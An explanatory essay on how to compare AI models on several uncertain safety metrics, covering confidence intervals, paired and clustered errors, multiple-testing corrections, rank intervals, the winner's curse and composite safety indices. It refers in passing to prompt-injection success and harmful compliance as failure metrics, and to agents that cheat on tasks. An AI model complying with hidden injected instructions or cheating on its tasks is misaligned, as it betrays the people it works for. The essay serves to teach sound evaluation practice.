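# Choosing among AI systems when several safety metrics are all uncertain

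## The decision and the statistics it needs

Anyone who selects an AI model, or decides whether to release one, usually has several safety scores to consider. Evaluators give the model a set of test cases, such as requests for help with a crime or web pages that conceal hostile instructions, and a scorer (a person, a program or another AI model, working from a rubric) labels each response safe or unsafe. The model's failure rate is the share of cases in which it does the unwanted thing. Different sets of cases measure different kinds of misbehaviour, and the model that does best on one kind may do worse on another. Each rate also rests on a limited number of cases, so a second test of the same size would give a somewhat different figure. Whoever makes the choice has to decide how to weigh one kind of failure against another and how far to trust the rates.

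Developers face this choice when a new model is ready to replace an old one, and buyers face it too. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives the example of a Norwegian public agency that is about to pilot a locally run model for guidance on public services. The agency has to decide which of several candidates is safer in Norwegian and under Norwegian policy and data rules. Some buyers will rely on published comparisons instead of running their own tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched one such comparison on 1 December, a safety index that combines five evaluations and is meant to help users and decision-makers choose models. The index rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. A model that becomes more cautious often refuses more requests of both kinds, which is one common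 reason safety metrics disagree.

### Three models and three metrics

In an invented example, a buyer is choosing among three models, A, B and C, and has results for three metrics. Harmful compliance means carrying out a request that the model should refuse. Prompt-injection success means that an attacker's instruction, hidden in material the model reads, diverts it from its task. A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. Each metric has 400 test cases, and lower is better. The buyer has also set a limit for each metric, which is the highest failure rate it will accept.

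| Metric | A: failures (rate) | B: failures (rate) | C: failures (rate) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 8 (2.0%) | 12 (3.0%) | 14 (3.5%) | 5% |
| Prompt-injection success | 24 (6.0%) | 16 (4.0%) | 28 (7.0%) | 8% |
| False refusals | 36 (9.0%) | 20 (5.0%) | 38 (9.5%) | 12% |

Model A has the lowest rate of harmful compliance, one percentage point below B. B has the lowest rates on the other two metrics, two points below A on prompt injection and four points below A on false refusals. A buyer who cares most about harmful compliance might lean towards A because of that one point, which is a difference of four responses out of 400.

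### A failure rate is an estimate

Model A complied with 2% of the 400 requests tested, but the buyer wants to know how often it would comply across all requests of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to estimate that rate from the test results, and several later papers on the statistics of language-model testing build on it. The methods are much older, and evaluators were already using some of them. OpenAI's evals framework and the Inspect framework computed standard errors, and a few projects, including the Llama 3 technical report and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, had published error bars. Miller complained that most evaluators printed the best score in bold without testing whether chance could explain its lead.

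The method starts from an assumption: the test cases are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible cases. The observed failure rate is then an estimate of the rate in that population. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the rate that unlimited testing would give, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the failure rate and n the number of independent cases. For A's harmful compliance this is √(0.02 × 0.98/400), or 0.70 percentage points. For B, at 3%, it is 0.85 points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

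A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. A's interval for harmful compliance runs from 0.6% to 3.4%, which includes B's observed rate of 3%.

Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide, however, and the better procedure is to put an interval around the difference. When the two estimates are independent, their squared standard errors add:

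SE(A − B) = √(0.70² + 0.85²) ≈ 1.1 points

So the one-point gap between A and B is slightly smaller than its standard error. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3.2 points in A's favour to 1.2 points in B's. We would expect these results if A were somewhat safer on this metric, but they would not be unusual if the two models were equally safe.

### Rates near zero

The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution when the sample is large. Safety failures are rare, and the rarer an event is, the larger the sample must be for this approximation to be accurate. The problem is clearest when a model has no failures in the test. Its estimated standard error is then zero, so the formula gives a zero-width interval at 0%, as if 400 passes had proved that the model can't fail.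 But a model with a true failure rate of 0.75% would pass all 400 independent cases about one time in twenty.

The textbook 95% interval remains unreliable even when a sample contains failures. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it in 94.5% of samples of 591 cases but in only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all samples. Their interval just reaches 0.5% at 591 cases and stops just short of it at 592. An evaluator can't avoid this by choosing a favorable sample size, because that would require knowing the true rate beforehand.

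Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found the same weakness in simulated language-model evaluations. With 100 test items, 95% intervals covered the true value 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller tests. They advise against the normal approximation for anything below a few hundred items. Miller recommends it for evaluations with a large number of questions, so they mostly disagree about what counts as large. For safety metrics, the number of failures is probably a better guide than the number of cases, because a test with 400 cases may have only eight failures.

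One remedy is the interval Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed at the candidate rate instead of the observed one. This prevents the interval from shrinking to zero width when the observed rate is zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, which uses the results to update a prior distribution over possible rates. For A's eight failures, Wilson's method gives 1.0% to 3.9%, while the textbook formula gives 0.6% to 3.4%. The textbook formula therefore puts the upper end, which a cautious buyer looks at, half a percentage point too low.

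### Comparing models on the same items

The standard error of 1.1 points treats the tests of A and B as if they had nothing to do with each other. If both models faced the same 400 requests, they shared whatever luck went into the choice of requests, and an unusually tricky set would have raised both rates together. A paired comparison subtracts B's result from A's on each item and then averages the differences, which removes the shared luck. In Miller's formula the saving depends on the correlation r between the two models' item results:

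SE(A − B, paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts the correlation between frontier models on popular evaluations at 0.3 to 0.7. Those evaluations mostly measure ability, so the range is less certain for harmful compliance. If it held there, the standard error of the gap between A and B would fall from 1.1 points to between 0.9 and 0.6. Even with a correlation of 0.7, the one-point gap would be only 1.6 standard errors, short of the conventional threshold of 1.96.

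The table gives only totals, so the buyer cannot make this calculation without knowing which items each model failed. That detail can change the standard error considerably. Suppose B also failed all eight of the items that A failed. The models would then disagree on only four items, all in A's favour, and the paired standard error would drop to 0.5 points, making the gap two standard errors wide. Four items are far too few for the normal approximation, however, so the gap is weaker evidence of a real difference than two standard errors would suggest. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

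Miller gives an example in which a paired analysis changes which model looks better. Two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, compete for a deployment that requires coding and mathematics. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on one benchmark, with a paired standard error of 0.7 points. Dreadnought leads on two others, by 3.1 points (standard error 2.1) and 2.7 points (standard error 1.7). Dreadnought leads on more benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead is more than twice its standard error, because it comes from a benchmark of 5,000 questions while one of Dreadnought's comes from 164.

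Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that pairing gives a standard error for each pair of models but not for a model on its own, so the error bars on a leaderboard cannot in general reflect pairing.

### Test cases that come in families

The formula for the standard error assumes independent cases. Safety tests often break that assumption. An evaluator may write one attack and generate ten wordings of it, or run the same agent scenario many times. A model that falls for one wording will probably fall for the others, and the tenth wording then adds little information. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding a term for every pair of cases in the same family:

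SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i is the result on case i (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), s̄ is the average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different cases from the same family. The products are mostly positive when cases in a family tend to fail together, which increases the standard error, and they cancel out when the cases are independent. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with a naive standard error of 0.44.

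Survey statisticians use a shortcut called the design effect when planning a test. It is the factor by which the variance grows when cases come in families, and it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. If the example's 400 prompt-injection cases were ten wordings each of 40 attacks, and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. A's standard error on that metric would rise from 1.2 points to 2.3, about what 108 independent cases would give.

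*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem template. Over repeated draws, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, naive 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates, a method related to the clustered standard error, raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates vary. Qiu came closer to 95% by using an estimate of ρ from earlier test results. A large number of cases therefore doesn't guarantee a precise estimate if they come from a few underlying attacks.

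### Noise from the items and noise from the answers

Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same request can draw a refusal on Monday and compliance on Tuesday. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* observes that evaluation pipelines often ignore this and treat models as deterministic functions. Miller separates the randomness of the answers from the luck in the choice of items with a standard identity, the law of total variance. If a model fails item i with probability q_i, the variance of a single result splits in two:

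p(1 − p) = Var(q_i) + average of q_i(1 − q_i)

The first term, item-sampling variance, arises because requests vary in difficulty and the test includes only a sample of them. The second, repeated-answer variance, arises because the model can respond differently to the same request. Asking each question K times and averaging the scores divides the second term by K but does not change the first.

The benefit of collecting several answers per item depends on how a model's failures are spread across items. Of two hypothetical models with a 2% failure rate, one always fails on 2% of requests and never on the rest, while the other has a 2% chance of failing on any request. With one answer per item, both have a standard error of 0.70 points over 400 items. Ten answers per item would cut the second model's standard error to 0.22 points but would not change the first's, because its failures depend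 entirely on which requests are in the test. Real models fall in between. In Miller's example, the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Two answers per item then reduce the variance by a third, four by half, and no number by more than two thirds.

Ten answers to each of 400 requests give 4,000 labels, but using n = 4,000 in the formula would overstate the test's precision, because answers to the same request are correlated. Miller also warns against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Doing so can shift the score itself, and a buyer who will run the model at its normal setting needs to know how it behaves at that setting.

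The split also determines what an error bar refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a February report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those. The same distinction applies to failure rates. For a claim about the fixed benchmark, the only noise is the variance across repeated answers to the same item. A claim about the wider population must also allow for variance from the choice of items, so it needs a wider interval.

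According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, computed across items, suits generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also propose a hierarchical model, which can narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions.

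Most buyers want the generalized figure, because their users will not type in the 400 requests from the test. The fixed-benchmark figure is enough when only the listed requests matter, for instance when a contract requires a model to withstand a specified set of known attacks. Neither figure covers requests of a different kind from those in the benchmark. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats the match between test inputs and real use as a requirement separate from sample size, and adding more cases of the same kind does not help meet it.

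### Three terms for comparing several models

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. Miller gives a formula for the number of cases needed for a chosen power. Detecting a true gap between 2% and 3% with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 3,800 cases if the two models' results are uncorrelated across cases and about 1,900 if the correlation is 0.5. The example has 400 cases, which without pairing is enough to detect a gap of about three points with the same power. The lack of a significant difference between A and B on harmful compliance is therefore poor evidence that they are equally safe.

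The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding among a set of tests. Comparing three models in pairs on three metrics takes nine tests. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, running each at the 5% level would give a 37% chance of at least one false finding.

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Checking for dominance requires no judgement about which metric matters more. In the observed rates, neither A nor B dominates, because A leads on one metric and B leads on at least one other. But A's lead has a standard error of 1.1 points, so one model could dominate the other in the true rates.

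## Ranking models with intervals and corrected tests

A buyer who starts with a dozen candidates will usually deploy one, so the buyer eventually has to turn the scores into an order. Ranking does this without requiring a decision about how many false refusals are worth one harmful answer. It also works with metrics on different scales, because it uses only whether one model scored better than another. Critics usually object that ranks look more certain than they are, and advocates of ranking answer that a leaderboard can publish the uncertainty as well. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) propose that leaderboards show, beside the raw ranks, how often each model would hold each position if the test tasks were redrawn. On this view, an order is sound as long as readers can see which parts of it the data support.

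### Counting the comparisons

Ranking K models on one metric means comparing every pair, which takes K(K − 1)/2 tests. With d metrics the total is dK(K − 1)/2, or nine tests in the three-model example. Ten models on the same three metrics would need 135 tests. If all ten were equally safe, running each test at the 5% level would produce about seven false findings on average.

Comparing four models in pairs takes six overlapping tests, which makes the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false finding) hard to guess. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one false finding appeared in 19% of 2,000 simulations, almost four times the 5% that a reader would assume. The rate would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but tests that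 share a model tend to go wrong together.

### Three corrections

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models had the same true rate. These p-values for the example come from an unpaired test because the buyer has only totals.

| Metric | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Prompt-injection success | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.063 |
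| False refusals | 0.027 | 0.81 | 0.014 |

When each of the nine comparisons is tested separately, two are significant at the 5% level. B has fewer false refusals than either A or C.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, here nine, which gives 0.0056. This keeps the chance of at least one false finding at or below 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the nine tests' separate chances. The smallest p-value, 0.014, is above 0.0056, so neither finding is significant after the correction.

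Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The thresholds rise because each difference accepted as real leaves one fewer test that could produce a false finding. In the example, the procedure stops at the first step because the smallest p-value, 0.014, exceeds 0.05/9.

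Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. An analyst who holds this rate at 5% and reports 20 differences should expect about one of them to be false. The analyst again sorts the p-values, but compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/9, then finds the largest k that passes and accepts the k findings with the smallest p-values. The first three thresholds are 0.0056, 0.011 and 0.017, and the example's three smallest p-values are 0.014, 0.027 and 0.063. None of the nine passes. The method's standard guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, whereas Holm's holds under any dependence between tests.

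Whether a result counts as significant can depend on which of the two guarantees is used. *ProactBench* (2026) ran 36 tests of whether scores on one benchmark correlate with scores on another, using 16 models. Recovery, one of its own measures, correlated significantly with three of six existing benchmarks. All three correlations remained significant after controlling the false discovery rate, but none did under Holm's correction. For a buyer drawing up a shortlist for further testing, a few false leads do little harm, so the looser false discovery rate standard makes sense. A public claim that one model is safer than another calls for the stricter family-wise standard.

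Correction also reduces power. Testing at 0.0056 instead of 0.05 takes about two thirds more cases for the same chance of detecting a real difference, so the 3,800 cases needed to separate true rates of 2% and 3% become about 6,300. Pairing can recover much of the lost power. Suppose the three models had been tested on the same 400 harmless requests and the correlation between B's and C's results was 0.3, the bottom of the range that Anthropic gave for frontier models on popular benchmarks. The p-value for B against C on false refusals would fall to about 0.004, which is below even Bonferroni's threshold. The buyer should therefore ask for item-level results before concluding that the data can't separate the models.

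Safety papers differ in whether they correct for multiple tests. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three models on ten agentic safety scenarios, which makes 30 tests, and states that it did not correct them. Many of the differences are so large that no correction would matter. On one scenario, for example, two of the models have rates of 4.1% and 70.7%. But on the same scenario the paper also marks the difference between 4.1% and 9.3% as significant, with a p-value of 0.016, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017 for 30 tests. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models under three kinds of prompt, planned 18 comparisons between prompts, and corrected for them by setting the threshold at 0.0028. Sixteen comparisons passed, because the effects ranged from 21 to 57 percentage points. These tests treated repeated runs of a scenario as independent, so the paper repeated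 them with one run per configuration, and 13 of the 16 differences remained significant.

Those effects came from changing a model's instructions. Differences between rival models near the top of a leaderboard are usually far smaller, so the correction matters more there. Mandujano Reyes compared six open models of similar ability on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three was no longer significant under a different but equally defensible statistical model, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

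### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

A list of significant pairs is awkward to read once there are more than a few models. A rank interval condenses it into the range of positions that each model could plausibly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build the interval by counting. If rank 1 is the safest of K models, then

best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly safer than this one

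worst possible rank = K − number of models significantly less safe than this one

If no test separates a model from any other, its rank interval is 1 to K, where K is the number of models. The intervals depend on which errors the correction covers. Under a marginal guarantee, each model's interval, taken alone, has a 95% probability of containing its true rank, while under a simultaneous guarantee, there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true ranks. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) constructs both kinds from confidence intervals for the differences in score. The models in the example rank as follows on false refusals.

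| Guarantee | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2–3 | 1 | 2–3 |
| Each model taken alone | 1–3 | 1 | 2–3 |
| All three models together, on this metric | 1–3 | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| All three models together, on all three metrics | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |

The same 400 requests can support "B is best" or no ranking at all, depending on how many statements the buyer wants the guarantee to cover. When each model's rank interval is computed separately, B's contains only first place, but A's includes first place too, because separate guarantees need not agree. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, warn that these marginal intervals are not enough for someone who selects a model after seeing the ranking. A buyer who will pick a winner after looking at all three metrics needs the strictest guarantee in the table, which leaves every position undecided.

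The unit of analysis matters as much as the correction. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The models separated clearly when every combination of question and wording counted as a separate observation, but when each subject counted as one observation, the intervals widened and three models could plausibly hold fourth place. The wider intervals are the relevant ones for conclusions about subjects outside the test.

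They also suggest an indifference margin, so that the test checks whether two models differ by more than a stated amount, such as two points. Without one, a large enough benchmark will give every model its own rank even when the differences are too small to matter.

### How much of a published order survives

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for these tests and applies it to nine models whose MMLU scores appear together in the Llama 3 technical report. Of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking, three (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after Holm's correction over all 36 pairs. Each of the three would have passed an uncorrected 5% test.

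The count of three is probably too high. Item-level results for these models are not public, so Chandrahas rebuilt them from the published averages and had to use an unpaired test. A paired test would separate more of the models if they tend to miss the same questions. The models are also old, the newest dating from 2024. Still, MMLU has 14,042 questions, about 35 times as many cases as each metric in the example. Safety tests are rarely that large. With 400 cases, the gaps would have to be about six times as wide to reach the same significance.

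Rankings based on votes show a similar pattern. On arena leaderboards, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Neuhof and Benjamini computed Holm-corrected rank intervals from one such set of votes for 45 models, each with more than 2,000 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first. The model in second place could have been anywhere from second to seventh, and the one in twelfth place anywhere from ninth to twentieth. The data therefore support much of the order, but mostly as a division into groups.

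### Rank intervals from resampling

The bootstrap is another way to build a rank interval, and it doesn't need pairwise tests. The analyst draws a new set of items at random from the original set, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then ranks the models on the new set, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains, say, the middle 95% of each model's ranks.

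Bootstrap intervals for ranks work poorly when models are nearly equal, the case that matters most. Suppose A and B are equally safe and A leads by luck. The resamples come from the original data, so A leads in most of them too. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals built from corrected tests contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases. Both kinds of interval assume that the analyst looks at the results only once; *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) gives intervals that stay valid when someone inspects the results after every round of testing.

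### The winner's curse

Sampling noise also biases the winner's score. Suppose K models have the same true failure rate p, and each observed rate equals p plus independent noise with standard error SE. No single estimate is biased. But the lowest of the K observed rates belongs to the model with the luckiest noise, and its expected value is

p − c × SE

where c is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution: 0.56 for two models, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. Choosing the model with the best score therefore also chooses good luck, and a second test will on average give that model a worse score. This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

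In the example, the three models together complied with 34 of 1,200 harmful requests, or 2.8%. If that were the true rate for all three, each model's observed rate would have a standard error of about 0.83 percentage points, and the lowest of the three observed rates would average 2.1%. A's observed rate is 2.0%, which is about what we would expect from the best-scoring of three identical models.

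The winner's curse shrinks when the models differ widely, because the best one then wins regardless of luck. Xu and colleagues work through two examples with two models and 500 tasks, where higher scores are better. When the true success rates are 50% and 50.5%, the winning score overstates the winner's true rate by about 1.2 points on average, and the worse model wins 43% of the time. When the true rates are 50% and 60%, the overstatement is less than a hundredth of a point.

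### RULER

Xu and colleagues combine a correction for the winner's curse with a measure of rank uncertainty in their Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report (RULER). RULER starts from a table with one row per task and one column per model, and uses a variant of the bootstrap that draws m tasks from the original N, with m smaller than N.

Drawing fewer tasks in each resample (m) than the test contains (N) deals with the problem of ties. Observed gaps between equally good models are due to chance, and their size is proportional to 1/√N. The noise in a resample is proportional to 1/√m, which is larger. When m is small enough relative to N, this noise far exceeds the chance gaps, and tied models change places across resamples about as often as they would across new tests. If m is too small, the noise also hides real differences. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, rounded down, which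 gives 268 tasks out of 500.

For each resample the analyst ranks the models again and looks at the one in first place. Its score in the resample will tend to exceed its score on the full set of tasks, and this excess is a small-scale copy of the winner's curse. The adjustment is the average excess over all resamples, scaled back to the full sample size:

adjustment = √(m/N) × average of (resample score of the resample's winner − the same model's full score)

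The leaderboard then subtracts the adjustment from the winning score. The same calculation applies to every other position. Each draw takes a whole row of the table, which preserves the correlation between models that do poorly on the same tasks.

The same resamples show how certain each model's rank is. The rank probability matrix records the share of resamples in which each model took each rank, and a model's rank interval covers the middle 80% of its ranks across resamples. RULER then goes down the leaderboard and sorts the models into tiers. It adds a model to the current tier if at least one rank lies within the intervals of every model in the tier, including the new one. Otherwise, the model starts a new tier.

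Xu and colleagues applied this to SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model and the software that runs it as an agent can fix 500 real software issues. Their February 2026 snapshot had 173 entries. Two tied for the lead at 79.2%, and RULER lowered both by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. Thirteen entries shared the top tier.

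They repeated the analysis on 13 other benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. Adjustments to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14. On 12 of them, more than one model shared the top tier. These four show the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Adjustment to top score (points) | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |
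| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points before adjustment and 0.73 after. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the average overstatement fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in any one winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the method removes the bias but not the ordinary noise. The method can also overcorrect, as in the two-model case with a ten-point gap, where it took off 0.18 points although there was almost no bias to remove.

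The score adjustment seems less sensitive to the analysis settings than the tiers are. SWE-bench takes its issues from 12 software repositories, and tasks from one repository may resemble each other. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation between tasks from the same repository, the adjustment for first place rose only from 1.12 points to 1.16 (the 0.9 above averages first and second place, because of the tie), but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. Widening the rank intervals from 80% to 99% enlarged it to 29. The figure of 13 therefore depends on the settings chosen. The result that allows for correlation is itself uncertain because there are only 12 repositories.

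### What carries over to safety scores

All 14 are capability benchmarks, covering coding, customer service, instruction following and the quality of written answers. The winner's curse also applies to safety scores, since it arises whenever a model is selected for its high score on a noisy measure. It is arguably worse there, because the bias makes the chosen model look safer than it is.

Choosing the best of three models introduces less bias from luck than choosing the best of 173 on a leaderboard. Failure rates near zero also have small standard errors, which keeps the bias small in absolute terms. But the bias can still be large relative to the failure rate. In the example, the luckiest of three identical models would appear to have a failure rate about a quarter lower than its true rate.

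The bootstrap also handles rare failures poorly. If a model had no failures in the original test, it has none in any resample. It then comes first or ties for first every time with the same perfect score, so the method makes no correction for luck, however small the test was. Xu and colleagues also treat the recorded answers and the judges' labels as fixed, so their figures leave out the noise that would come from running a model again or having a scorer relabel the answers.

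A buyer can avoid the bias more simply by testing the chosen model again on fresh cases and using only the new result to estimate its failure rate. Because those cases played no part in the selection, any luck that helped the model win doesn't bias the new estimate. The retest doesn't show whether a different model should have won.

### A handful of votes

Some researchers have asked how little of the data would have to change to reorder a ranking. They mostly study arena leaderboards, which turn votes into ranks with the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry gives each AI model a strength θ and sets the probability that model i beats model j at 1/(1 + e^−(θi − θj)). The leaderboard ranks models by the strengths that best fit all the votes.

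*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also tested reversing votes. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing five or reversing three changed the leader. Changing the leader on MT-Bench took 92 removals or 46 reversals, even though it has only 3,355 comparisons. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because of its expert annotators and carefully written prompts.

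These figures are less alarming than they sound, because both teams searched for the most influential votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random instead, the overall ranking barely changed. If a few votes can unseat the leading model, it was already nearly tied with another, and a rank interval would have shown this. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, which counts two neighbouring models as having swapped places only if their confidence intervals no longer overlap. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average, but still only 19 removals on the Chatbot Arena votes. The results are most worrying when someone has a motive to tamper with the votes.

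The same exercise is easy to do by hand for a safety test. A leads B on harmful compliance by four responses, so B would move ahead if five of A's 392 passes became failures, which could easily happen with a different scorer.

### One metric at a time

The main objection to ranking is that a model's position on one metric can't be inferred from its position on another. *Mind the GAP* reports that safety in text does not transfer to safety in an agent's tool calls. In the example, A comes first on harmful compliance and B on the other two metrics. More data would narrow the rank intervals for each metric, but the buyer would still have to decide which metric to follow. Ranks also hide the size of the differences. A's one-point lead on harmful compliance and B's four-point lead on false refusals each count as one place.

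A leaderboard can publish a rank interval for every metric, and there are also methods for combining ranks across metrics. The Friedman test, a standard way to compare several models over several datasets, adds up each model's ranks and tests whether the totals differ by more than chance would explain. In the example, the totals are 5 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C, which came last on all three metrics. If the ranks were random, totals at least this uneven would occur 19% of the time. Three metrics are too few for the test to detect much, since the p-value would be 0.028 even if every metric ranked the models in the same order.

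In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini offer a hierarchical method for predicting a model's rank on an untested task. They compute the model's rank interval on each tested task, sort the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and cut off a chosen share at each extreme. The remaining range is the prediction. It is valid only if the new task comes from the same population as the old ones. That is plausible for school subjects or variants of one kind of attack, but much less plausible for harmful compliance and false refusals, which often move in opposite directions. Neuhof and Benjamini acknowledge that their method doesn't handle several metrics, and they recommend merging the metrics into a composite score before ranking. The buyer still has to decide how much each kind of failure should count in that score.

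## Combining the metrics into one safety index

A safety index combines several safety metrics into one number. In its simplest form it is a weighted average of failure rates:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where x_j is the failure rate on metric j and the weights w_j add up to 1. With equal weights the three models in the example score 5.67% (A), 4.00% (B) and 6.67% (C), so the buyer would choose B.

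One argument for an index is that choosing a system requires weighing the metrics against each other anyway. A buyer who studies the three rates and picks system A has weighted them without recording how. An index puts the weights in writing, so colleagues can dispute them.

An index is also less noisy than its parts, because chance errors in different metrics partly cancel. A's index has a standard error of 0.66 percentage points, while its three failure rates have standard errors of 0.70, 1.19 and 1.43. Using an index reduces the number of pairwise tests from nine to three. B's lead over C is 2.67 points, or 2.9 standard errors, and its p-value of 0.0035 is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017 for three tests. None of the nine separate comparisons was significant after correction.

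### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December shows how many choices go into a single safety score. Its five evaluations are FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The firm developed AA-Safety-Adversarial itself, to test whether models still refuse under common attack techniques, and took the other four from public evaluations. The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless requests about the same types of harm. The firm calls this a "refusal-weighted mean" and gives refusals priority because of the nature of the harms covered.

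An arithmetic mean of this kind has the form

index = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate

with w above one half. In the example, an index built only from harmful compliance and false refusals would keep B ahead of A until w reached 0.8, because A is one point better on the first and four points worse on the second. The type of mean matters as well. With w at two thirds, a model that refuses every request scores 67 out of 100 on an arithmetic mean and zero on a harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either rate is.

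The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. The firm has also put off malicious tool calls, deception and sycophancy to later versions, so a buyer who needs an agent that won't cheat on its tasks will need other evidence.

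Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to imitate what a motivated attacker could do. The index therefore compares proprietary models, including any filters their developers have added, with open-weight models without filters. Its score will understate how safe an open-weight model is for a buyer who plans to run it behind a filter.

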